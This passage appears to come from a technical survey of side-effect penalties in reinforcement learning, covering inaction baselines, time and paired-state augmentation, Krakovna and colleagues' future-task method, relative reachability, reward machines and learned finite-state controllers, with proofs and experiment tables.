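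An algorithm whose state includes only the vase cannot predict the penalty for waiting. While the vase is safe, the penalty is 0 if the next step is step 2 or 3, and 1 if it is any later step. An agent that lifts the vase off at once waits nine times and is penalized seven times, so the penalty for waiting appears to be 7/9, or about 0.78. An agent that lifts the vase off with its third action waits seven times and is penalized every time, so the penalty appears to be 1. The apparent penalty for an action therefore depends on the agent's policy, which changes as it learns.

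### Adding a clock

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a closely related problem. Many learning tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, and an agent that doesn't know how much time remains gets conflicting evidence about the value of the same state, which results in what they call "an inaccurate average". In their simplest example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap, which gives a reward of 1 for the jump and then −1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step. An agent that doesn't know the time remaining can't learn this plan if the episode lasts more than one step, and the best it can do is never jump.

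Their remedy is to include the time in the state. They picture a time-dependent MDP as a stack of ordinary MDPs, one for each time step, in which every action leads to a state in the next layer. On the belt, "vase safe at step 2" and "vase safe at step 6" become different states. The penalty for waiting is always 0 in the first and always 1 in the second, which removes the conflict.

A clock is enough here because the baseline world is deterministic and every episode starts in the same way, so the time step determines the baseline state. The designer can therefore let the agent do nothing for one whole episode, record the state at each step, and look up the state for the same step in later episodes, without a simulator. If episodes start in different ways, the learner also needs to know the starting state.

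Adding a clock multiplies the number of states in a table by the number of time steps, but it gives a neural network only one extra input. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the input of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used deep learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks, and report significantly better and more stable performance. This suggests that networks can make good use of a clock, but it is only indirect evidence for side-effect penalties because their clock tracked the end of the episode, not a baseline.

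### Adding the baseline state

The alternative is to add the baseline state itself, so that the learner's state becomes the pair $(s_t, s'_t)$. Here $s_t$ is the agent's state and $s'_t$ is the baseline state at the same time step, written $b_t$ above. On the belt, "safe for the agent, intact in the baseline" and "safe for the agent, broken in the baseline" are now different states.

To count the states each way, let the vase be in one of six conditions: at one of four places on the belt, safe, or broken. The clock runs from 0 to 10.

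| What the learner sees | Possible combinations | Combinations that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| The vase | 6 | 6 |
| The vase and the clock | 6 × 11 = 66 | 24 |
| The vase and the baseline vase | 6 × 6 = 36 | 12 |

The pair must include the baseline vase's position on the belt, even though the penalty depends only on whether that vase is broken. Without the position, the learner could not tell that the vase is about to fall.

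The paired state needs fewer combinations than the clock because nothing changes in the baseline world after step 4. Only the clock distinguishes steps 4 to 10 from one another. If the episode lasted 1,000 steps, 2,004 combinations of vase and clock could occur, but still only 12 pairs.

The agent sometimes needs to tell those steps apart for another reason. Suppose the effort of smashing a safe vase subtracts 2.5 points. Once the baseline vase is broken, smashing is worthwhile if at least three steps remain but not if only two remain, yet the paired state is the same in both cases. If the episode really ends after a fixed number of steps, the state should include the remaining time whatever the penalty is, as Pardo and colleagues argue. The pair is enough when the problem continues indefinitely with discounting, which is the setting of the general result.

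### Why the pair gives an ordinary decision process

Let the world have finitely many states and actions. Let $\pi'$ be a baseline policy that chooses its action from the current baseline state alone and never changes. Start both worlds in $s_0$, and let a simulator run the baseline world with its own random draws. Write

$$P'(x' \mid s') = \sum_{a'} \pi'(a' \mid s')\, P(x' \mid s', a')$$

for the chance that the baseline world moves from $s'$ to $x'$. The claim is that the pairs form an MDP with transition probabilities

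$$\tilde P\big((x,x') \mid (s,s'),a\big) = P(x \mid s,a)\; P'(x' \mid s')$$

and reward $r(s,a) - \beta\, d(x;x')$.

To prove this, suppose that any history ending in the pair $(s,s')$ is followed by the agent taking action $a$. The agent's next state is drawn from $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$, regardless of the earlier history. The next baseline state is drawn from $P'(\cdot \mid s')$, which also doesn't depend on the earlier history and is the same at every time step because $\pi'$ is fixed. The draws are independent, so their probabilities multiply, and the product depends only on the current pair and the action. The penalty compares the two states in the next pair, so it depends only on the current transition, and the process on pairs is therefore an MDP.

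The enlarged problem also has the same solution as the original. Every sequence of events earns the same total reward in both, since only how the state is described has changed. In an MDP, a policy that depends only on the current state can do as well as any policy that depends on the whole history. The best policy on pairs is therefore the best policy for the original penalty, even among policies that use the full history of both worlds.

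Standard results then apply. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the convergence theorem for Q-learning in a form that lets the reward depend on the next state, as this penalty does. Under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates, the estimates therefore converge to the optimal action values for pairs. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) traces the theorem to Watkins's 1989 outline and the full proof he published with Dayan in 1992. Side-effect penalties need no new theorem as long as the deviation measure is computed beforehand. If the agent learns that measure too, an argument like the one Turner and colleagues gave for a reward that changes during learning is still necessary.

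The agent has to keep visiting every pair that can occur. The belt agent will never see the vase at the second place while the baseline vase is at the third, so that pair can be dropped. Many of the other pairs occur at most once per episode, so the agent needs endless restarts, and each restart also resets the baseline world.

The proof depends on $\pi'$ being fixed. If the designer kept replacing the baseline policy with the latest version of the agent, $P'$ would keep changing, and so would the problem the learner is trying to solve. A baseline policy that needs memory, such as watering the plants every third day, is easier to handle because the designer can add the day count to the pair. The proof doesn't require independent random draws, though in a random environment they affect which counterfactual world the agent is compared with.

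### How much larger the problem becomes

In the worst case there are $|S|^2$ pairs. In a room with ten vases, each whole or broken, $|S|$ is 1,024 and there are 1,048,576 pairs. But each pair can be described as a room with twenty vases, ten of which the agent can't touch. A table has to hold a value for every pair, while the input to a neural network only doubles in size.

A deterministic baseline needs far fewer pairs. Starting from $s_0$, the baseline world passes through $m$ distinct states and then repeats, because a deterministic process in a finite world must eventually return to a state it has already been in. There are therefore at most $m|S|$ pairs. In an episode of $T$ steps, $m$ is at most $T+1$. On the belt, $m$ is 5. In a world where nothing moves by itself, $m$ is 1, so the enlarged state space is no larger than the original. A finite memory that keeps only what matters for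 the reward may need even fewer than $m|S|$ states.

The agent also needs less experience than the number of pairs would suggest, because no action affects the baseline half. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) study MDPs of this kind, in which one part of the state is controllable and the other evolves by itself, like the weather or a share price. They measure learning by regret, the total reward that the agent loses by not acting optimally from the beginning. Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, the leading term of the regret bound is of order $H^2\sqrt{S_c S_u A K}$ for a standard algorithm and $H^2\sqrt{S_u K}$ for theirs, where $S_c$ and $S_u$ are the numbers of controllable and uncontrollable states and $A$ is the number of actions. If both halves have $|S|$ states, the second term is smaller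 by a factor of $\sqrt{|S|A}$, or about 71 with 1,000 states and five actions. In a test with a taxi that had to avoid random traffic jams, their algorithm was close to optimal within a few episodes, while the standard one needed thousands.

The bound does not carry over directly. Maran and colleagues assume that the agent already knows how the controllable part works and has to learn only the rest. In a side-effects problem both parts follow the same physical laws, so an agent that knew one would know the other and have nothing left to learn. Their reuse of data should carry over. They let a single observation update many entries of the table, because what happens to the uncontrollable part doesn't depend on the controllable one. Here, what happens when the agent pushes a vase doesn't depend on the baseline world either. If a simulator can supply the next baseline state for every $s'$, one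 real push can update the value of pushing in all the pairs that share the same $s$. This takes more computation but no more experience.

### The future-task method

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) make the fullest use of paired states in work on side effects. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. So they add an auxiliary reward for being able to complete an unknown future task, which starts from the state where the current task ends.

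Each future task $i$ is to reach a goal state $g_i$, and in the experiments every state is equally likely to be the goal. Let $N_i(s)$ be the number of steps the best policy for this task takes to reach $g_i$ from $s$. Without a baseline, the task contributes $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$, which is the reachability of the goal.

This simple version creates an interference incentive. Suppose a dish of sushi is either uneaten or eaten, and by default someone eats it on the first step. Let $F_0$ be the probability that the future task requires the uneaten dish, and $F_1$ the probability that it requires the eaten one. The agent can prevent the meal for as long as it likes, and can still allow it later if the task requires an eaten dish. From the first step onwards, allowing the meal brings $\gamma\beta F_1$ in auxiliary reward and preventing it brings $\gamma\beta(F_0 + \gamma F_1)$. Preventing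 it is better whenever $F_0 > (1-\gamma)F_1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent will prevent the meal unless the future task is at least a hundred times as likely to require an eaten dish as an uneaten one.

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues run the baseline policy from $s_0$ for as many steps as the agent has taken, which gives $s'_t$. They then imagine two agents setting out for the same goal, the real one from $s_t$ and a reference agent from $s'_t$. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes only when both are there. The value of the task is therefore a function of the pair:

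$$V_i(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right]$$

The slower agent's time to the goal determines the value. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reference agent five steps from the goal, the real agent gets $0.9^5 = 0.59$ whether it needs two steps or five, but only $0.9^7 = 0.48$ if it needs seven. If the sushi is lost in the baseline world, the reference agent can never complete a task that involves it. Such a task is worth 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by protecting the sushi.

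The full auxiliary reward for a pair $(s,s')$ is

$$\beta\, D(s)\; \mathbb{E}_i\big[V_i(s,s')\big]$$

where the expectation is over the possible future tasks and $\beta$ is their importance. The factor $D$ is $1-\gamma$ while the current task continues and 1 in a terminal state, because Krakovna and colleagues read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the current task is cut short at any given step.

Their first proposition is that the formula for $V_i$ solves the Bellman equation on pairs. We can check this in a deterministic world. If both agents are at the goal, both distances are 0 and the value is 1. Otherwise, each agent not yet at the goal moves one step closer, so the larger distance falls by one and the value rises by a factor of $1/\gamma$. Multiplying by the discount factor $\gamma$ gives the original value, as the equation requires.

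Krakovna and colleagues state the proposition for random worlds too, but their proof for that case assumes without justification that the best route to the goal alone is also the best alongside a reference agent. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose a safe route takes three steps, while a risky one takes one step or five with equal probability. Alone, the risky route is better, with a value of 0.745 against 0.729. With a reference agent three steps from the goal, arriving early adds no value, so the risky route is worth only 0.660, while the safe one is still worth 0.729. The formula gives 0.660, but the Bellman equation, which takes the best action, gives 0.729. The published algorithm sends both agents along their best solo routes, so the formula correctly describes what the algorithm computes.

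### The link to relative reachability

In a deterministic world with distances $n$ and $n'$, the value of a task is $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$, which equals $\min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'})$. Relative reachability charges the agent $\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n,\, 0)$ for the same task, and

$$\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n,\, 0) = \gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^n,\gamma^{n'})$$

The agent cannot influence $\gamma^{n'}$, because it belongs to the baseline world. Applying this penalty therefore creates the same incentives as giving the agent the auxiliary reward, at least if the agent can't choose when the episode ends. The future-task method thus gives a rationale for relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues now describe as somewhat ad hoc, and a reason to combine it with the initial inaction baseline.

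The ten-step belt shows how much the deviation measure matters. Keep the same baseline and twelve pairs, but let the penalty be relative reachability over the six states, with a discount factor of 0.99 for the distances. The penalty for doing nothing is still 0. Smashing the vase at once now gives a total penalty of about 1.49 over the episode, because a broken vase can't become anything else. Rescuing it and keeping it safe gives about 1.01, nearly all of it from the first three steps, when the agent can no longer have the vase on the belt. From step 4 the baseline vase is broken, and the penalty is less than 0.002 per step because the agent could still break its own vase in one step. The original penalty was 7 for the rescue and 3 for the smashing, so the better measure reverses their order. The agent still has some incentive to offset, but smashing the rescued vase in time for step 4 would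 lower the total by only about 0.01.

### Why the method does not reward interference

The second proposition is that in a deterministic environment no policy can earn more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy does. The proof can take one future task and one time step at a time. Let $n$ be the distance to the goal from the agent's state and $n'$ the distance from the baseline state. Whatever policy the agent follows,

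$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} \le \gamma^{n'}$$

because the larger of two distances is at least as large as the second. The right-hand side is what the baseline policy earns, since an agent that follows it is always in the same state as the reference agent. Averaging over tasks and adding up the discounted steps preserves the inequality, because the weights are the same on both sides. In a random environment the argument fails, because an agent that does nothing can still drift away from its simulated counterpart.

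The proof gives every step the weight $1-\gamma$, as if the episode never ended. But the method also allows the agent to end the episode, which makes the weight jump to 1. Suppose that by default all future tasks become impossible at step 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the baseline policy earns only about 3% of the possible auxiliary reward, while an agent that could end the episode at step 1 with its options intact would earn all of it. Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, this is an interference incentive, although an incentive to finish quickly is milder than one to take away someone's food.

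### What the experiments tested

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. In Sushi, the agent can take a direct route to its goal or a longer one on which it removes a dish from the belt. In Vase, the shortest route runs through a vase. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of the way, and taking the shortest route leaves the box permanently in a corner. Soko-coin-2 and Soko-coin-3 are variants of the puzzle game Sokoban in which two or three boxes stand between the agent and the same number of coins. Pushing the boxes against walls is quicker but irreversible. Collecting a coin is also irreversible, so the agent can't complete the task without making a permanent change.

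Krakovna and colleagues compared the future-task reward, with and without a baseline, with two alternatives: no auxiliary reward, and a reward for being able to return to the starting state. All the agents used Q-learning and learned the auxiliary reward as they explored, from a sample of ten future tasks. They learned the baseline from their own experience of no-ops, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had not yet tried one. Learning the baseline this way is a partial step towards the model-free baseline that Krakovna and colleagues had left to future work in 2018. Results were similar with a perfect model of the no-op. The researchers also chose $\beta$ more realistically than in 2018, as the highest value at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or 90% of it for the approximate agents. A designer can check this without a hidden measure of true preferences.

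The exact agents stored the auxiliary values in full. The approximate agents used a universal value function approximator (UVFA), a small neural network that takes a state and a goal and estimates how easily the agent can reach the goal from that state. The table shows the average number of interferences (in Sushi) or side effects (in the other environments) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training.

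| World | No auxiliary reward | Return to the start | Future tasks, exact, no baseline | Future tasks, exact, with baseline | Future tasks, UVFA, no baseline | Future tasks, UVFA, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.04 | 1.04 |

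The exact method with a baseline performed perfectly in the four worlds where it could run. Rewarding the agent for returning to the start failed in Box and Soko-coin, because the task forces an irreversible move, after which the agent has lost that reward and has no reason to avoid other irreversible moves. The approximate agents were less reliable, and in Soko-coin-3 they caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no auxiliary reward. The baseline made a difference only in Sushi, the only one of the five worlds where anything moves by itself. There it cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode, averaged over 50 random seeds.

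These results are weaker evidence about paired states than one might expect, because the learner apparently did not receive the baseline state. In the published algorithm, the policy chooses its action from $s_t$ alone, and the pair enters only the auxiliary reward. The reward therefore depends on a baseline state that the policy does not take as input, which is the problem the paired construction is meant to fix. Yet every exact agent converged to the optimal policy that Krakovna and colleagues had calculated separately.

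This is probably because the repair is unnecessary in these worlds. In four of them the baseline state never changes. In Sushi, the belt moves one square after every action, so the position of the dish serves as a clock. As long as the agent leaves the dish alone, the dish is where it would be in the baseline, and the agent's own state reveals the baseline state. The two states differ only after the agent has interfered, which the best policy never does. A harder test would be a task that makes the agent depart from the baseline, such as rescuing a vase. The 2018 vase world was such a task, and its policies also depended only on the current state, so the missing clock may have contributed to the convergence issues in that experiment. Training the same agents with a clock or a paired state would show whether it did.

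The exact method ran out of memory in Soko-coin-3 even without a baseline, so that failure isn't evidence against paired states either. Relative reachability and the future-task reward both need the distance from every state to every goal, which is $|S|^2$ numbers when every state can be a goal. Storing a separate value for every pair of states and every goal would take $|S|^3$ numbers. In a deterministic world, the formula with the larger distance avoids this because it needs only the two solo distances.

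## Reward machines and other finite memories

A paired state stores a complete second world, although the penalty may depend on only a small part of it. Instead, one can compile a history-dependent reward into a small automaton that stores just enough of the past to compute the next reward. This idea predates the literature on side effects, and there is already a theory of what a finite memory can and cannot do.

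### From temporal logic to automata

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, pointed out that designers often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, and that it is hard to work out by hand how much history the state should then include. In their method, the designer writes the reward as temporal logic formulas, each with a value, and an algorithm converts this specification into an MDP. The logic adds operators such as "previously" and "since" to ordinary true-or-false statements. For example, a designer can reward an agent for reaching a goal within five steps of a command, and the algorithm determines what the state has to record.

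Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, define when such an MDP can faithfully replace the original NMRDP. Each expanded state represents one original state plus some information about the past. The two processes must start in corresponding states and offer the same actions. Every possible transition in the original must have exactly one counterpart from each expanded version of its first state, with the same probability, and corresponding sequences of states must earn the same rewards. Any policy for the MDP is then also a history-dependent policy for the NMRDP with the same value, so solving the MDP also solves the NMRDP. Their smallest example has two states, and the agent earns a reward only the first time it reaches the second. One extra bit is enough to record whether this has happened, giving four expanded states.

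The 1996 algorithm lists the expanded states one by one, which lets it find the smallest equivalent MDP. But a world described by $n$ true-or-false variables has $2^n$ states before the algorithm adds anything. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), the same researchers, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, instead add a few variables about the past and never list the states. Together with the present state, these variables must determine the reward, and they must be updatable from their own previous values and the previous state. The second condition is why the learner on the conveyor belt needed the baseline vase's position and not just whether it was broken.

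### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, let the designer write the automaton directly. A reward machine is a finite-state machine with the following parts:

- a finite set $U$ of memory states, one of which, $u_0$, is the starting one;
- a set $F$ of terminal memory states, possibly empty, which end the task;
- a function $\delta_u$ that gives the next memory state, based on the current one and the events that have just occurred;
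- a function $\delta_r$ that assigns to each memory state its own reward function of $s$, $a$ and $s'$.

The designer also supplies a labelling function $L(s,a,s')$, which lists the relevant events in a transition. If the machine is in memory state $u$ when the agent takes action $a$ and moves from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the reward $\delta_r(u)(s,a,s')$ and the machine moves to state $\delta_u(u, L(s,a,s'))$.

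Toro Icarte and colleagues use the example of a robot that should bring coffee to an office without breaking the decorations on the way. The reward machine starts in a memory state that means "no coffee yet" and moves to a second state when the robot picks up a coffee. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 only in the second state. Breaking a decoration ends the task without a reward.

The reward is not Markovian in the robot's position, but it is Markovian in the pair $(s,u)$, for much the same reason as with paired states. The chances of reaching each next state $s'$ depend only on $s$ and $a$, and once $s'$ is known, the functions above fix the next memory state and the reward. For a machine that has not yet reached a terminal memory state, the transition probabilities are therefore

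$$\tilde P\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

These probabilities and the reward depend on nothing before the current pair, so the product of environment and machine is an MDP with at most $|S| \cdot |U \cup F|$ states. Every sequence of events earns the same reward in both descriptions, and any algorithm that finds an optimal policy for an ordinary MDP will find one for the product.

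### Learning about every memory state at once

A larger state usually means that the agent needs more experience. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid much of this cost because they know how the machine works, even if they don't know how the world works. Suppose the robot reaches the office without coffee. It earns nothing, but the designer can calculate what the same move would have earned if the machine had been in the "has coffee" memory state. Their method, called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), does this for every memory state $\bar u$ after each real move:

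$$Q(s,\bar u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,\bar u,a) + \alpha\left[\delta_r(\bar u)(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',\bar u',a') - Q(s,\bar u,a)\right]$$

where $\bar u'$ is the memory state that would have followed $\bar u$. If $s'$ or $\bar u'$ is terminal, the future value is left out.

This is legitimate because the memory doesn't affect how the environment changes, so the observed $s'$ is a fair sample of what $a$ does in $s$, whatever the memory state. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these extra updates still converges to an optimal policy. The agent also needs to explore less, since each visit to a state and action now updates every combination of that state and action with a memory state. The data reuse suggested above for paired states is a special case, in which the memory state is the baseline state.

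(The word "counterfactual" has two meanings here. In CRM it refers to a different memory attached to the same real move. In a side-effect penalty, it refers to a different course of events.)

### What a finite memory can distinguish

A reward machine with one memory state can express any Markovian reward, including a stepwise inaction penalty. With more states, it can also give the same transition different rewards after different histories, as long as those histories fall into finitely many classes that regular expressions can describe. Regular expressions are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition, such as "coffee, then any number of other events, then the office".

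No reward machine can count without limit. Suppose the reward depends on exactly how often the agent has visited a room. A machine with ten memory states must be in the same state for at least two of the eleven visit counts from 0 to 10. After that, the same events produce the same rewards in both cases, even if the rewards should differ. The machine could still count up to nine and treat every larger number as nine.

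The initial inaction penalty depends on the history only through the starting state and the number of steps taken. If the starting state is fixed, a finite machine only has to track facts about the number of steps. It can track whether that number is exactly three, at least four, or two more than a multiple of seven, but not whether it is prime. A baseline in a finite deterministic world requires only facts that a finite machine can track.

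### Why a deterministic baseline fits into a finite machine

Let $I(s)$ again be the state reached from $s$ by one no-op, so the baseline state at time $t$ is $b_t = I^t(s_0)$. A deterministic baseline in a finite world must eventually revisit a state. Let $b_j$ be the first baseline state that repeats an earlier one, $b_i$. The baseline passes through $i$ states once, then repeats a loop of $j-i$ states forever.

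The machine therefore needs $j$ memory states, $u_0$ to $u_{j-1}$, and $j$ is at most $|S|$ because the states before $b_j$ are all different. Each one leads to the next, and the last leads back to $u_i$. The reward function attached to $u_k$ is

$$\delta_r(u_k)(s,a,s') = r(s,a) - \beta\, d(s';\, b_{k+1})$$

This reproduces the penalty exactly at every time step, however long the episode. The argument also works for any other deterministic baseline policy that chooses its action from the current baseline state. The machine is unusual in that its transitions don't depend on events. It is a looping clock with a record of the baseline world attached to each position.

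Two of these memory states can be merged if they give the same reward to every transition, now and after any continuation. On the ten-step belt, the baseline vase occupies four places in turn and is then broken, which gives five memory states. But if the penalty depends only on whether the vase is whole, the last place on the belt can be merged with "broken", because in both cases every later comparison is with a broken vase. This leaves four memory states and ten pairs of vase and memory that can occur, instead of the twelve counted above.

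The saving can be much larger. Suppose a room contains a wall clock with 720 positions, and nothing else moves by itself. The baseline world then repeats after 720 states. If the deviation measure does not depend on the clock, all 720 memory states merge into one. They would not automatically merge under relative reachability over all states, because its average includes states that differ only in the position of the clock hands.

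However, a bound of $|S|$ helps little when $|S|$ is enormous. A six-digit counter that advances once per step takes a million steps to repeat, and if the penalty depends on its reading, merging can't reduce the number of memory states. Listing a million states is wasteful when six digits describe them, which is why Bacchus and colleagues argued in 1997 for adding variables instead of states. If the counter had no limit, the baseline would never repeat, and no finite machine could reproduce the penalty unless episodes had a maximum length.

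### Approximating a random baseline

In a random world, a designer might charge the agent for its average deviation from all the baseline states that were possible at that time. Let $\mu_t(b)$ be the probability that the baseline world is in state $b$ after $t$ steps. The penalty for reaching $x$ at time $t$ is then

$$\beta \sum_b \mu_t(b)\, d(x;b)$$

The distribution $\mu_t$ changes predictably, but it may never repeat. Suppose a cat knocks the vase over with probability 0.1 on each step unless the agent has put the vase somewhere safe. Under the baseline policy, the vase is still whole after $t$ steps with probability $0.9^t$. For an agent that has saved the vase, the average deviation is $1 - 0.9^t$, which is different on every step. A machine with finitely many memory states has only finitely many reward functions, so it cannot reproduce this penalty exactly.

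It can come close if the baseline distribution settles down to a limit $\mu_\infty$. Measure the remaining distance by

$$\Delta_t = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_b \big|\mu_t(b) - \mu_\infty(b)\big|$$

If the deviation measure always lies between 0 and 1, replacing $\mu_t$ by $\mu_\infty$ changes the average deviation by at most $\Delta_t$, whatever state the agent is in. Now take a machine with $N+1$ memory states that uses the correct distribution for the first $N$ transitions and the limiting one from then on. For every policy, the error in the expected return is at most

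$$\varepsilon_N = \beta \sum_{t=N}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Delta_{t+1} \;\le\; \frac{\beta\, \gamma^N \Delta_{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

The second step holds because $\Delta_t$ never increases. A policy that is optimal for the machine's reward therefore falls short of the true optimum by at most $2\varepsilon_N$, since that reward may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the chosen one, each by up to $\varepsilon_N$.

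In the cat example, $\Delta_t = 0.9^t$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\beta = 1$, a machine with one memory state, which compares the vase with a broken one from the start, has an error of up to 8.3. With 51 memory states, the error is at most 0.026, out of a total penalty of up to 100. Discounting alone gives a bound of $\beta\gamma^N/(1-\gamma)$, which holds even if the baseline never settles, but reaching 0.026 that way takes more than 800 memory states. If the baseline distribution ends up cycling through several distributions, as it might with a lift that always moves on to the next floor, the machine can end in a loop of memory states instead of a single one.

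Two extensions of reward machines seem well suited to this problem. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus et al., 2021) lets the memory change state at random. In its version of the office, the coffee machine has a 10% chance of making weak coffee, which earns the robot nothing. The cat's baseline would need only two memory states, "whole" and "broken", with a 10% chance of moving from the first to the second. However, an agent that can see this memory knows whether the baseline vase has broken in this run and can act on that knowledge, so it is no longer optimizing the average penalty. If the memory is hidden, the expected penalty depends on the time again, and the original difficulty returns.

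*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) studies machines with deterministic memory and random rewards. It proves that two such machines lead to the same optimal policy if their expected rewards agree after every sequence of events. For baseline penalties, this means that a machine that tracks time can penalize the agent for its deviation from one randomly drawn baseline state, instead of computing the average deviation.

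Their algorithm for learning a machine from observed rewards is less helpful, because it assumes that noise never hides the difference between two reward distributions with different means. With the cat, every penalty on a saved vase is either 0 or 1, and only the frequencies change over time, so this assumption fails and the designer would have to write the machine.

### A machine for the hybrid baseline

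So far the machine has only had to keep track of time, but a hybrid of the two inaction baselines requires more. The hybrid runs a no-op rollout from the start of the episode and restarts it from the agent's current state whenever the agent receives a task reward, so that the agent has no reason to undo what it was rewarded for.

For a deterministic world, let the memory state be the current baseline state $b$. On each transition, the agent pays $\beta\, d(s'; I(b))$, and the memory then changes as follows:

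$$b \leftarrow \begin{cases} s' & \text{if the transition brought a task reward} \\ I(b) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The memory has to reflect both the state in which the last reward arrived and the number of steps since then. If a robot earns its reward in a kitchen with the tap running, the baseline kitchen may be flooded twenty steps later but not two steps later. With the tap off, it would not flood at all. The current state of the rollout reflects both facts, so $|S|$ memory states are still enough. The labelling function has to indicate when a reward arrives and which state the agent is in at that step.

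Suppose the agent earns a task reward for lifting the vase off the belt. The deviation measure is again 1 if the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other.

| Course of action | Total penalty, initial inaction baseline | Total penalty, hybrid baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Lift the vase off at once and keep it safe | 7 | 0 |
| Lift it off at once, then smash it with the fourth action | 0 | 7 |
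| Smash it with the first action | 3 | 3 |

Once the vase is safe, the hybrid baseline is also a world with a safe vase, and the second and third plans swap order. The machine now needs five memory states instead of four, because "safe" has become a possible baseline.

Here the penalty is computed before the rollout restarts. If the rollout restarted first, the deviation on every rewarded step would be 0, and the agent could do any amount of damage without penalty through the same action that earned its reward. A small drawback of computing the penalty first is that an agent that rescues the vase with its fourth action, just as the vase would have fallen, receives a penalty of 1 on that step, but no further penalty for the rescue.

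The designer also has to decide what counts as a task reward, since that determines when the rollout restarts. The hybrid baseline becomes the stepwise baseline if the rollout restarts on every step, and remains the initial inaction baseline if it never restarts. Many reward functions include a small negative reward for each step, which presumably should not trigger a restart.

Here the agent's actions can change the memory, which they could not do when the machine was only a clock. The product is still an MDP because the proof above allows the memory to depend on the transition. Maran and colleagues found faster learning when part of the state is beyond the agent's control, but that result no longer applies directly. CRM still applies if the designer can compute $I$, because the environment's transitions don't depend on which baseline the machine stores.

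### Side effects that depend on what the agent did

Researchers have used finite memories to control side effects that depend on history in a different way. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, consider a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians when it drives fast through puddles. People may put up with this once or twice, but not all the time, so the harm depends on how often the car has done it, which the navigation state does not include.

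The method has three stages. First, the agent collects trajectories, and an oracle, typically a person, labels each one as causing no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. Second, the EM algorithm fits a finite-state controller to these examples. The controller moves between its nodes with probabilities that depend on high-level features such as "fast" or "puddle", and predicts the side-effect category when the trajectory ends. Third, a linear program finds the best policy for the product of controller and environment. The designer limits how much of the original objective the agent may give up, called the slack, and how often each category of side effect may occur.

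Srivastava and colleagues tested this on two 15 × 15 grids. In one, an agent pushes a box to a goal and may dirty a rug on the way. Dirtying up to 25% of the rug is a mild side effect, and dirtying more is a severe one. The agent can avoid this by wrapping the box, at a cost of 5. The other grid is the driving task, where driving fast through puddles is a mild side effect if it takes up more than 25% of the route and a severe one if pedestrians are nearby.

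| | Box pushing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories for training / testing | 75 / 305 | 300 / 1,155 |
| Prediction accuracy, four nodes | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Prediction accuracy, seven nodes | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| Prediction accuracy, eight nodes | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| Severe side effects, original policy | 95% of runs | 100% of runs |
| Severe side effects, new policy with 20% slack | 0 | 0 |

The new policies, which used eight nodes for box pushing and seven for driving, caused no mild side effects either. With 15% slack, the method still found an acceptable policy for driving but not for box pushing.

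These are good results for such small controllers, though they are weaker evidence for the value of memory than they seem. Srivastava and colleagues compared their method with one that has no memory, which left severe side effects in at least 94% of runs in nearly every setting. But that method also failed in 97% to 100% of runs on side effects that can be avoided without memory. They attribute this to how it divides the slack evenly among states. With a total slack of 5 and a discount factor of 0.99, each state gets 0.05, which is too little for the agent ever to wrap the box.

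The results in the table also come from tests that allowed no side effects. An agent that wraps its box at the start doesn't need to know how much of the rug it would have dirtied. In further tests, Srivastava and colleagues varied the controller's size and the limits on mild and severe side effects. With eight nodes for box pushing and seven for driving, the agents avoided all side effects under all three combinations of limits. The 25% rule for driving might still cause trouble on longer routes. Deciding whether puddles make up more than a quarter of a route means comparing two counts that can both grow without limit, which no deterministic finite automaton can do for routes of every length. This may be one reason accuracy levels off a little above 90%.

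In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) address the same kind of side effect but use a supervised learning model instead of the controller. They report that it scales to both discrete and continuous environments.

### The agent's own history and a world that never happened

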